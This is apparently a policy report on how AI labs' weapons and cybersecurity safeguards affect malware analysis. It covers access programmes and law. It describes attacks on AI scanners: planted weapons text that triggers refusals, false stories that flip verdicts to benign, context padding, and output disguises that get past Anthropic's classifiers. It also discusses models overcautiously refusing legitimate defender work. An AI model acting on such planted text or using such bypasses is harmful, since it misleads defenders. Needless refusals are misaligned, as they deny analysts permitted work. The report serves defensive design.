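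Anthropic's threat report describes five cases, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people used its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons. In one, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic's classifiers kept the researcher from using its more capable models, and the company estimated that the weaker ones gave only limited uplift, mostly in data analysis and study design. According to Capital FM, none of the biology cases involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos models.

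The safeguard seems to have worked as Anthropic intended, though it's hard to know what the researcher would have achieved with a stronger model or no model at all. The work was also dual-use, since it could have helped scientists spot dangerous strains early. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such use is. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* quotes the company as saying that a 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science".

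The company said that its 2025 models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, were far too weak to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biology. For today's models, it said, "we cannot make that same assurance". This statement expresses uncertainty and is not a finding that today's models can give such help.

The best experiment points towards less uplift, at least for novices. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work in biology, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some without. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about equal in size, four people with the models and five without them completed it.

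So few people succeeded that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The result is still evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 model could turn most beginners into competent laboratory scientists. It doesn't cover models from 2026 or trained researchers, who already have the practical skills that beginners lack. Most of the people in Anthropic's cases were trained researchers.

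Restrictions by one lab may also just send people to other models. In the case of the mosquito-borne virus, the user reached Claude through another company's platform, which automatically passed refused prompts to models with looser safeguards. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator regained access with new identities. The effect of a refusal therefore depends on how much weaker the other models are at biology, and that gap could narrow as open-weight models improve.

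### What defenders would lose

Malware like Hades and GuardBreaker contains no weapons material, so defenders would lose almost nothing if a model declined to decode or explain such material.

Defenders could lose a great deal if labs restricted the analysis of malware like Stuxnet or fast16. An engineer whose plant is under attack has to know which machines the malware targets and what it's doing to them. Learning only that the program changes some settings may not be enough to keep the plant safe. The plant's own staff can supply some of that knowledge, but Symantec had to ask strangers for help with Stuxnet, and fast16 went unexplained for years after somebody uploaded it. A lab that withholds explanations from everyone would slow down investigations in which a delay could cause physical harm.

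## Designs that allow analysis without releasing weapons information

A defender usually needs to know what a malicious file does, and a report can cover that without any technical content about weapons. A scanner's developer can deal with most planted weapons text without help from the AI lab. Embedded CBRN content is harder to handle, because only whoever controls the model's output can stop the model from decoding and explaining a document.

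### Ordinary tools before the model

Socket's advice about Hades, in the report that k-reel reposted, mostly concerns things a scanner can find without a language model. These include Python startup files that run code, unexpected JavaScript files, code that downloads Bun, and newly added compiled components. Pattern-matching rules can find all of these, and a comment about weapons has no effect on such rules. WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* (2026) interprets Socket's remarks as a rule that static tools should run before the model. That goes a little further than Socket did, but it makes sense because the scanner will already have some results to act on if the model refuses.

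These tools need little computing power, but somebody has to write the rules and update them when attackers change their methods. They also miss some malware. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) took 50 malicious Windows programs and added a false story to a part of each file that never runs, presenting the program as a security product. Windows Defender had detected 39 of the originals, but it missed 10 of those after the change. The researchers think the added material disturbed the file features that Defender's rules match. Defender detected none of their 40 malicious Linux programs, even before any change.

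There is still a good reason to use a model. VirusTotal's model found two data-stealing programs that every antivirus engine had missed. Janosik of ESET told Help Net Security that other layers should back up a model, including behavioural analysis, reputation systems and sealed-off test machines.

A developer can also give the model a narrower task. Guzmán Lorenzo describes CASCADE, Google's system for deobfuscating JavaScript, in which Gemini only identifies the functions that set up the unscrambling. Ordinary compiler software does most of the remaining work, and the system succeeds on 98.93% of code from a standard obfuscation tool. Planted text has less opportunity to mislead a model with such a narrow task, although a classifier could still block the request.

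None of this helps with embedded CBRN content, because ordinary decoding tools have no weapons safeguards and will decode a sensitive document just as they would a password stealer.

### Marking the file as evidence

Fetterman advises treating a file's text as evidence, not as instruction. A developer can do this by putting the analyst's question in one part of the request and the file in another, and marking the file's beginning and end with a label that the attacker can't guess. The developer also instructs the model to report as a finding any text in the file that is addressed to it. This takes a few lines of code, but it can't guarantee that the model won't follow instructions in the file because, as ESET explains, current models have no dependable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

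A model that treats text as evidence can still be misled by it. In the *ALIBI* tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 35 of the unmodified Windows programs malicious. Adding blunt commands to call the file harmless changed none of those verdicts, but adding a false story that contained no commands and gave an innocent explanation for the suspicious behaviour changed 30 of them to benign. Choi and colleagues then told the model that attackers controlled the text and that it should verify any claims. This roughly halved the benign verdicts, but the model still judged 42.9% of the samples benign.

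Guzmán Lorenzo found the same weakness with misleading variable names. He asked Claude Opus 4.6 to check each name against what the code did, and in some runs warned it that the names might be hostile. The model kept wrong names in all nine of these runs.

Choi and colleagues propose having ordinary software check the claims in a file before the model reads them. If a program is presented as coming from a well-known company, for example, the software would check its digital signature and report to the model whether the claim is verified, unverified or contradicted. They didn't test this. The check should help against false claims of innocence, but it wouldn't prevent a refusal triggered by a request for help with a weapon, because such a request contains no claim to check.

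Marking a file as evidence may also have no effect on safety classifiers like those on Fable 5, which Anthropic uses to check files as well as questions. The label affects how the main model treats the text, but a classifier that screens by subject still detects weapons text in a labelled file. Labelling the file as hostile could even make a refusal more likely, since Guzmán Lorenzo counted more refusals when he framed a request as a security question.

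The lab could fix this by adding marked malware samples to the harmless examples it uses to train the classifier. But people seeking help with weapons could then put their own questions inside the same markers, so the lab would still have to check the answers.

### Removing comments that never run

The Hades and GuardBreaker attackers both put their weapons text in a comment. A parser, which is software that works out the structure of code, can remove comments before the scanner sends anything to the lab, so the classifier has no weapons text to react to. Removal is therefore more useful against a classifier than marking is, and it takes almost no computing power. This argument is based on how the two attacks work, and nobody has measured how much removal helps.

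Attackers could respond by moving the text from the comments into a variable that the program never uses, or into a part of a compiled file that never runs, as in the *ALIBI* test. Removing all unused text would be a mistake, because readable strings are some of the best clues to what a compiled program does. A script can also read its own source file and extract a payload from a comment, so deleting comments could hide the malware from the scanner.

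It's therefore better to keep the comments and inspect them separately. A simple rule could report that a file contains 99 lines of weapons-related text without passing the text to the model. That finding is useful in itself because few genuine packages would contain a request for help with a weapon. Planted text can't be encrypted, which makes it easier to detect, but the rule would need to cover many languages and spellings.

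Ordinary software can also remove padding. ESET mentions an npm package whose main file repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window before the model reached the malicious script. A scanner could replace the repetitions with one copy and a count.

### Treating a refusal as an alert

ESET recommends that a missing answer trigger further checks. To do this reliably, a scanner should look for a valid verdict instead of trying to recognise refusals. If the developer requires every answer to contain one of a few verdicts in a set format, an empty response, a refusal and half a report all fail that test, and the scanner sends the file to another check.

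This works whether or not the refusal has a marker. It also avoids searching for typical phrases, which often caused errors in the program that Campbell and colleagues used.

A refusal is also evidence that the file may be malicious. In the hypothetical day of scanning, a refused file was about 33 times as likely to be malicious as an average file at the lower false-positive rate, and about 3.5 times as likely at the higher one. A scanner could use refusals to decide which files a person reviews first.

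A block is a more useful clue when it comes with a reason. Anthropic already returns a category with most blocks, and UK AISI's Inspect tool can record every category that a request triggered. A biology block on a package that has nothing to do with biology deserves urgent attention. But Anthropic lists only cybersecurity, biology, development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and general harms, and some blocks have no category. A block caused by a comment about nuclear weapons might therefore appear under general harms or without a category.

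A lab could also report which passage caused the block, so that the scanner could remove it, resubmit the file and inspect the passage separately. But people testing ways to get past the safeguard would then learn exactly what to reword. A lab would have to weigh that risk before offering the feature to everyone.

Developers should also start a new conversation for each file. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* recommends resetting the conversation after a refusal. If a scanner doesn't reset it, the model will still read the weapons comment from the earlier file and could refuse to analyze the next one too.

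### A second model

ESET says that no single language model should have sole authority to declare code safe. The *ALIBI* results are good evidence for this. The false story that misled Gemini 2.5 Pro so often never led GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7 to return a benign verdict, though they returned verdicts short of "malicious" for 71.4% and 42.9% of the programs respectively. The story may not have caused all of these verdicts, because Choi and colleagues chose the 35 programs based on Gemini's original verdicts.

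A scanner that consults a second model only after a refusal would have missed this attack, since Gemini returned a verdict every time. To catch it, a company would have to run the second model on every file, or at least on a sample of the files the first model clears. Running both models on every file costs more and adds the second model's false positives.

The second check should also work differently from the first. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the errors of Anthropic's probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. Two models from the same lab may well refuse the same file. Refusals of weapons text probably overlap even between models from different labs, because most labs train their models to avoid the subject.

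A company can avoid the lab's classifiers by running an open-weight model on its own machines, so Hugging Face and Lee recommend having a tested one ready. The evidence for this approach comes from an investigation of attack commands, so a company should test its model on malicious files, with and without planted weapons text, before relying on it.

Using a local model keeps a document with embedded CBRN content off a lab's servers, but it also removes the lab's control over the output. Any employee with access could ask the model to decode and explain the document unless the company running the model sets its own limits.

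### Checking the answer together with the request

A lab could judge a malware scan mainly by the model's answer. If the file contains a question about weapons and the model answers only that the code steals passwords, the exchange as a whole is harmless. Anthropic's exchange classifier can assess the answer together with the file, and the company says it uses a system of this type to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5.

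However, the exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* first assesses the prompt alone, then checks the answer as the model writes it. It could therefore block a file with planted text before the model starts to answer. To benefit from the comparison, the lab would have to let some alarming files through and wait for the answer.

This would rely more on checking the answer, but the computing power required is no longer a serious obstacle. Anthropic's first exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing power than its older pair of separate checks, but refused about half as many ordinary requests (0.038% compared with 0.073%). The later system with the probe needed 3.5% as much computing power as the old pair.

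A lab could also examine an exchange more closely when its subject is alarming. According to the same paper, OpenAI uses a quick topic filter to decide which exchanges need a second check that takes more computation. Planted weapons text would trigger the filter, and the outcome would depend on whether the second check recognised the text as part of a malicious file.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging cybersecurity requests by their technical content, because malicious users can lie about their purpose. The framework's criteria are technical complexity, how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how serious the attack could be, how much the answer would help defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it.

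The framework doesn't cover weapons, but its reasoning applies well to malware reports. Analysts constantly need lists of a program's behaviours but rarely need a weapons document explained, so a lab could allow the lists and refuse the explanations without having to guess which users are honest.

### Restricting the answer to a fixed form

The lab could offer a malware service that returns only a fixed form containing a verdict, a list of behaviours and network indicators. The model would read the whole file, and software between the model and the customer would discard anything that didn't fit the form. This would handle both planted text and embedded content, as long as the lab didn't also block the file at the input. It would work even if a jailbreak in the file gained complete control of the model, because the software would still filter the model's answer.

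Models can already answer in a fixed format. Choi and colleagues had theirs return one of four verdicts, a confidence score and a short explanation. But a customer who sets such a format can remove it by changing the prompt, so it works as a safeguard only if the lab enforces it. These tests measured accuracy, not whether the answers released weapons information, so the case for enforcing the format on CBRN grounds depends on which information defenders need.

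The form has to be narrow. A list of 50 behaviours, each marked yes or no, carries at most 50 bits of information. An English letter usually takes eight bits, so the list could hold about six letters of a hidden document. Twenty web addresses of 50 characters each could hold 1,000 characters, enough for a long paragraph, so the lab's software would have to confirm that each address appears in the program or that the program contacts it on a test machine. A free-text explanation or a visible summary of the model's reasoning could leak much more.

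Without an explanation, analysts couldn't ask follow-up questions and would find it harder to notice a bad verdict. A confidence score would help a little. In the *ALIBI* test, GPT-5.5 Pro became less confident about some programs without changing its verdict, and a scanner that recorded only verdicts would have missed this.

### Withholding one passage

A less severe option is to withhold only the weapons material and explain everything else. Before the model reads the file, the scanner could replace a large block of data with a note of its size and position, so that neither the classifier nor the model would receive the material.

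But malware often keeps its payload in such a block. The poisoned ensmallen package had sixteen encrypted payloads, and a scanner that skipped every encrypted block would have missed most of the malware. ESET warns that attackers could disguise malicious code as confidential data, and they would have a strong reason to if scanners skipped anything labelled sensitive. Any withheld block would need another check, such as running the program on an isolated machine to see whether it executes anything from the block.

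Alternatively, the model could decode everything, report on the code and replace the weapons passage with a vague label. This is more likely to find a hidden payload, but it withholds the weapons information only if the model recognises the passage or an output check catches it.

Partial withholding also depends on where the decoding happens. If an AI agent works on the customer's computer, it may save the decoded document there before it writes a report that omits the passage. To withhold the passage from the customer, the lab would have to do the decoding on its own servers and return only the report. That would suit a scanning service like VirusTotal's better than the hands-on investigations by G DATA and AGID. Like the fixed form, partial withholding still needs testing on real malware.

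### Falling back to a weaker model

Anthropic already uses fallback, in which a weaker model answers when the first model refuses. This gives a scanner another chance to get a verdict when malware contains text planted to trigger a refusal, and it limits how capable a model the requester can use when the malware contains actual weapons information. Developers can name up to three fallback models, and the response identifies which model answered, so a scanner can flag verdicts from a weaker model for an extra check.

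The attacker can make this expensive, because Anthropic charges for a biology block even when it comes before any output, and charges separately for the fallback request. A comment about biological weapons in a very large file could therefore make a security company pay for two attempts to read it. Anthropic says that it charges for these blocks to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose categories with few false positives.

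After a conversation falls back, Anthropic usually sends its later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour. If a scanner puts many files in one conversation, planted text in the first file could therefore move the rest to a weaker model. This is another reason to use a new conversation for each file.

Falling back to a weaker model does not limit what that model writes. In the mosquito-virus case, a platform passed refused requests to models with looser safeguards, and its user was the sort of person the safeguards were meant to stop. Decoding a document may also require less ability than advising on a weapon, so a model too weak to give useful advice might still decode the document.

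### One file in two systems

A hypothetical program shows how an input block and an output limit differ. It steals passwords from web browsers and sends them to two addresses. One version has a comment containing planted text about weapons. The other has no comment but carries a 60-page technical document about a chemical weapon, encrypted with a key hidden elsewhere in the program.

The first system uses an input block. A classifier checks the file for weapons material before the model reads it, and nothing checks the model's answer. The second uses an output limit. The model reads the whole file, but the customer receives only a verdict, a list of behaviours, network addresses and a vague label for any sensitive content.

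An analyst and an impostor each submit both versions. The impostor pretends to analyse malware to get help with a weapon. He wrote the comment himself and hopes for an answer to it. He got the encrypted document from someone else and can't read it.

| File and sender | Input block | Output limit |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text, from the analyst | A refusal, and no analysis | "Malicious", password theft, two addresses, and a note about decoy text |
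| Planted text, from the disguised requester | A refusal | The same report, with no answer to his question |
| Encrypted document, from the analyst | A full analysis, possibly including the document | "Malicious", password theft, two addresses, and a note that sensitive content was withheld |
| Encrypted document, from the disguised requester | Possibly the whole document, decoded and explained | The same report, without the document |

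The input block stops the file that contains no weapons information and lets through the one that does, because the classifier cannot recognise the information when it is encrypted. In both cases, the output limit gives the analyst enough information to block the two addresses and change the stolen passwords. The disguised requester learns that the program steals passwords and contains something sensitive, which he probably already suspected.

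Real systems do better than this input block. Anthropic also checks answers and trains its models to refuse, so Anthropic might stop the model from revealing the document, though this could cut off the analyst's report partway through. The example also overstates how well the output limit would work, because it assumes that the model judges the file correctly and finds everything in it.

### Where an output limit falls short

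Checks on a model's answers block some harmless ones and miss some harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes testers who got past Anthropic's older output classifier by having the model disguise its answers so that they looked harmless when read without the question. The disguises made the model less useful to the testers. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that disguised both requests and answers. Anthropic still considered the weakness serious because other disguises might reduce the model's performance less.

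Checking the question and answer together helped, but expert testers still found universal jailbreaks against one of the newer versions, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. In tests of the final version, people made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. A narrow form should be harder to exploit than a check on free text because it leaves much less room for a disguised answer. It should also cause fewer false positives, since marking "decoy text: yes" doesn't require any words about weapons.

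Some investigations are harder to accommodate because they need the withheld material, as those into Stuxnet and fast16 did. If malware contains documents stolen from a weapons laboratory, somebody has to read them to find out what the thieves took.

In these cases, a stricter form would hinder the investigation, while a looser one would reveal more to anyone who submitted the same file. The lab can't solve this by examining the file more carefully, because an engineer at a sabotaged plant and someone posing as one may send the same file.

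## Who may ask: access programmes and law

When an engineer and an impostor send the same file, a lab can tell them apart only by checking who they are. Anthropic and OpenAI do this through trusted access programmes, in which people prove their identity, describe their work and get a model with looser safeguards. The programmes for security teams loosen only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the model can still refuse to help a verified malware analyst because a file contains a comment about biological weapons.

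Some legal limits apply no matter how carefully a lab checks its customers. Courts have hardly begun to work out how these limits apply to the output of an AI model.

### What a security team has to prove

Anthropic introduced the current form of its security programme in October 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's general models have conservative safeguards that block most cybersecurity work, and that defenders need a way past them. Its current help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes three tiers. Defense Access covers malware analysis and incident response, Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on systems, and Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids. The US government helps Anthropic review applicants for Specialized Access.

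OpenAI began a similar scheme in February 2026. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* calls the scheme an "identity and trust-based framework". The scheme is now part of Daybreak, the company's range of security products. According to OpenAI, the Daybreak Blue tier is for defensive work, including malware analysis, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and vulnerability research.

A malware analyst would normally start with Defense Access or Daybreak Blue.

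| | Anthropic, Defense Access | OpenAI, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Organisations, governments, and adults on eligible paid plans |
| Identity | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie; organisations add their registration details | Identity check for individuals; organisations may have to supply verification details |
| Account security | Multi-factor sign-in; access keys replaced every seven days | A physical security key for individuals; separate rules for organisations |
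| Time for a decision | Two-day target | No target in the help pages |
| Use in work for customers | Needs separate approval | Not allowed |

Approval doesn't remove every cybersecurity block. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports Claude Opus 5.5's results on ten multistage hacking exercises, each attempted five times. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. These exercises were attacks, so Anthropic presumably wanted Defense Access to stop most of them. The results don't measure how often malware analysts would be blocked, but Anthropic warns that approved users may still see some blocks on work that their tier permits.

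OpenAI's own test separates the two kinds of refusal described at the start. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue removes the system-level cybersecurity guardrails from GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing them raised the share of requests the model completed, in a set asking for advanced attack techniques, from 1.5% to only 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. The model would probably complete a larger share of malware analysis requests, which are milder. But when malware contains planted weapons text, a lab could switch off its biology classifier for security firms and find that the model itself still refuses.

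Access also depends on the model. OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for Daybreak Blue users, so a team that only wants to analyse malware would need Daybreak Red to loosen them. Anthropic's programme covers its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable, so a company that built its scanner on Fable would have to switch to one of the covered models to benefit.

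Google has offered security models to selected organisations, starting with the experimental Sec-Gemini v1 in April 2025. It doesn't appear to have published eligibility rules as detailed as those of the other two companies.

### A file in two categories

If a verified analyst submits a poisoned genetics software package that steals passwords, the malicious code could trigger a cybersecurity check, and the genetics content or a planted comment could trigger a biology check. The analyst's approval helps only with the cybersecurity check.

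Anthropic adjusts only its cybersecurity safeguards for approved users, and safeguards from other domains "like research biology" still apply in every tier. It doesn't name chemistry or nuclear weapons, but the word "only" strongly implies that those safeguards stay on too. OpenAI writes that "other safeguards" continue to apply. Its checks on biology, chemistry and nuclear weapons probably stay on for verified analysts, but it doesn't mention these subjects in its Daybreak terms.

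Moving to Mythos might not help either. IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor that quotes Anthropic's documentation, reports that Mythos 5.1 has the same expanded safeguards on dual-use biology research as Mythos 5.

Both companies run separate programmes for biologists. Anthropic says its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals safeguards that are more permissive for biology-related work. The programme was invitation-only at first, but in *Claude Mythos 5.2* Anthropic invites life science researchers to apply. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before it lets the model give more detail in dual-use areas, and it still blocks anything associated with weaponisation.

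A security company isn't an obvious candidate for either programme. Even if it got into both of Anthropic's programmes, the cybersecurity terms don't specify whether the two approvals could apply to the same request. Approval meant for biologists would also be an odd way to deal with planted text, since the analyst doesn't want any biology explained.

A more suitable approval would let a verified analyst's file past the biology check on inputs but keep the check on the answer. Neither company's security programme offers this.

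Under Anthropic's rules for security products, a company that wants to extend its approval to customers' files must apply again for each service. The "constrained product" category covers tools whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. In October Anthropic wasn't yet reviewing applications for such products, but it now accepts them under Defense Access and aims to answer in about a week. A malware scanner that returned only a verdict and a list of behaviours would fit this category well. But Anthropic wrote the rule to keep hacking ability away from strangers, and meeting it doesn't make the biology check less strict.

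OpenAI is stricter and doesn't let customers use Daybreak for outside users or customer-facing work. It directs companies that want to do so to a separate partner programme. A security firm that scans its customers' software therefore couldn't rely on ordinary Daybreak approval.

### Monitoring after approval

A lab that loosens a safeguard usually monitors use more closely. Anthropic requires members to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. The default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days. Members with an existing exemption can keep it. Anthropic is also developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will run automated monitoring on data in the customer's own cloud storage. OpenAI lists identity checks, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations among its controls.

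Data retention is awkward when malware contains CBRN information. A stolen weapons document inside a sample would stay on the lab's systems for weeks, and Anthropic's staff might read it because Anthropic normally requires human review of automated safety flags. Local models avoid this, but nobody outside the company running them would be there to notice misuse.

### Small teams, emergencies and stolen accounts

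A fair objection to verification is that it favours people with credentials. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked one morning and Anthropic approved about three hours later. The newsletter suggests that early approvals went to people with public work tied to a known organisation, such as published research or conference talks. That is one person's experience, and Anthropic has since changed the programme. Even so, a hospital's only IT worker may have no such work to show and may first hear of the programme when a scan fails.

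Foreign responders face further uncertainty. When assessing applicants, Anthropic considers their legal environment, the risk that someone could divert their access, and the risk that a government could compel them to share it. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Government security teams can apply for Defense Access, so Ukraine's CERT-UA might qualify, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it would weigh these factors for an agency defending a country at war. The uncertainty matters in practice because ESET, a Slovak company, was among those who found weapons text in real attacks.

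The companies reply that they are widening access. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to increase the number of eligible organisations in the United States and abroad. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also describes putting the model inside security products that smaller teams can use without their own red team. In April, OpenAI planned to reach thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*. Yet in August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were still seeing high refusal rates across leading models.

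Approval is faster than it was but can still be too slow in an emergency. Anthropic's target for Defense Access applications is two days, down from seven business days in an earlier version of the terms, but the intruder at Hugging Face needed only a weekend. Approved applicants may also have to wait for access. On many of Anthropic's and OpenAI's products, an administrator has to switch it on for particular staff or projects, and access to Mythos through an outside cloud provider can take about five more business days. Applicants whom Anthropic turns down can't reapply for seven days.

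Applying for access before an attack avoids the delay but, like testing a backup model in advance, helps only organisations that prepare. Programme members whom the safeguards wrongly block can also report suspected false positives through a form, according to an approval email from Anthropic (2026) that a customer published. These reports may improve the classifier over time, but they won't help with a scan already under way.

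Verified accounts are also valuable to thieves. Anthropic's seven-day limit on access keys and OpenAI's physical security keys should stop many thieves, but they don't prevent an authorised employee from misusing the model. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 users and Specialized Access to 25, but sets no default user limit for Defense Access, the tier for malware analysis.

Credentials don't reveal intent, especially in biology. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes cases from Anthropic's September threat report. In one, a researcher in an unsupported region reached Claude through American virtual servers and an automatically generated account. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the researchers' purposes were benign, but it cut them off because they combined sensitive work with attempts to hide it. The article doesn't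 suggest that any of them held trusted access, but some were qualified scientists who could look convincing on an application form.

Keeping cybersecurity and biology approvals separate limits the damage from a stolen account. Someone who steals a malware analyst's account gets help with hacking but still faces the biology safeguards. An account with both approvals would be much more dangerous in the wrong hands. This is a good reason not to give analysts the biologists' permissions, but not a reason to stop them from submitting the file and receiving a limited report.

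### The June 2026 export controls

Labs also have to consider how governments will react when a safeguard fails. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over the reported bypass of their cybersecurity safeguards. The order took effect immediately and required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

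Mythos 5 returned first to US organisations that the government had approved. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, called the episode the first known use of export control powers to pull AI software from public access, and reported that Anthropic had reached a series of agreements with the government. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* described the new limits as a response to the government's concerns. These limits included the stricter classifier described earlier, which also flags harmless coding work more often.

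The episode shows that a lab can face more pressure over a bypass than over blocking harmless work. One reported bypass led to all of Anthropic's customers losing access to its newest models for more than two weeks. When a safeguard blocks harmless work, customers complain and some may leave, but no government has withdrawn a model for that reason. A lab that has been through this will be tempted to widen its safety margin.

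The dispute concerned hacking, and nothing in the public accounts involves CBRN information or a malware scanner, so it doesn't show that the government wants labs to refuse malware that mentions weapons. Officials might well react more strongly to a leak of weapons information, but they might also accept a design that keeps such information out of the answer. Labs also face pressure in the other direction. A few weeks later, David Sacks complained that American models were overcautious.

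The suspension also gives labs a practical reason to verify customers. A company that knows who its users are could obey an order that applies to only some of them without switching off the model for everyone.

### Nuclear secrets

The June order restricted access to a model, but other laws restrict the information itself, and the strictest is about nuclear weapons. Section 11 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or formally removed from the category.

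The definition doesn't depend on where the data came from. The US government has long argued that such information is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out from public sources. Courts have rarely tested this doctrine, known as "born secret". In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author said he had used unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, and no appeals court ruled on the doctrine.

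A model that assembles weapons information from scattered public facts, or decodes a stolen document, would raise the same issue. Section 224 of the Act makes it a crime to pass on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that the data will be used to do so. It applies whether or not the person has the data lawfully. An analyst who unknowingly uploads a sample with a secret document inside probably has no such intent or reason, but one who recognises the document and posts the decoded text in a public report faces a much greater legal risk.

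How the law applies to a lab is uncertain. A model can't form criminal intent, so prosecutors would have to show what people at the company knew or had reason to believe. No reported court decision settles whether the company "communicates" data when its model produces them for a customer. A trusted access programme wouldn't solve the problem, because a private company can't clear anyone to receive Restricted Data.

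Planted text like the GuardBreaker comment contains no Restricted Data, so a report that mentions it discloses nothing secret.

### A nuclear classifier built with the government

Secrecy also makes it hard for a lab to write its own rules, because it can't train a classifier on secrets that the government isn't free to share. Anthropic worked around this with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The two described the result in August 2025.

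The NNSA gave Anthropic a shareable list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on artificial conversations, so the NNSA did not have to reveal its secrets or Anthropic its users' chats. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful examples and flagged none of the harmless ones, which gives the 96% accuracy mentioned earlier.

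Anthropic reported that, in real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East when nuclear weapons were in the news. A further check that summarised the conversations together identified them as harmless. A malicious file with a planted nuclear question poses a similar difficulty, because it contains alarming words that only the context shows to be harmless. The published results don't cover such files.

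Anthropic described the classifier as part of its system for detecting misuse. If the classifier only flags conversations for review, GuardBreaker's comment might let the scan finish but make the security firm's account look suspicious. Reviewers would then need to know that the account belongs to a malware scanner, and a trusted access programme collects that information.

The partnership is a sensible way to decide what counts as dangerous nuclear information, because the lab doesn't have to guess. It could also decide what an analyst may receive. For example, the NNSA could check that the vague labels a model uses for embedded documents reveal nothing useful. Biology and chemistry are harder to handle this way, because most of the relevant knowledge is in open scientific literature and no single agency controls it.

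### Export rules on technical information

Other US rules cover technical information that isn't classified. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations control technology for many dual-use goods, including some chemical, biological and nuclear equipment. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations control technical data about military items, and the Department of Energy's Part 810 rules govern help with foreign nuclear programmes.

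Under the Commerce and State rules, showing controlled data to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export. Both sets of rules generally exclude information that is already public, so many reports on known malware would be exempt. The rules matter more for an unpublished design stolen from a chemical plant or an equipment maker.

Both agencies also exempt some transfers of encrypted information if the encryption meets certain standards and stays in place from sender to recipient. Malware authors are unlikely to have followed those standards. But the exemption reflects the distinction made earlier between holding a document and being able to read it. Making controlled information readable to a foreign national can be the regulated act.

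It's unclear who the exporter would be if a model decoded the file. The analyst supplied the file, the lab's model produced the readable text, and possibly neither the analyst nor the lab knew what was inside. As with Restricted Data, the question is untested for AI output. Until regulators answer it, a lab has some legal reason to withhold technical passages from customers whose nationality it hasn't checked, but almost none to withhold a verdict on the code.

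A separate criminal law, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), covers chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. It forbids people to distribute information on making or using weapons of mass destruction if they intend it to further a federal crime of violence, or know that the recipient intends to use it for one. A lab fooled by a disguised request wouldn't normally have that intent or knowledge.

### The European code of practice

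The European Union regulates how labs manage risk overall. Under its AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the public across the EU. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it.

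The code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to always assess CBRN risk, which covers help that makes an attack much easier to carry out or much more harmful. They must also always assess the risk of offensive hacking, so a lab that ignores malware can't satisfy the code.

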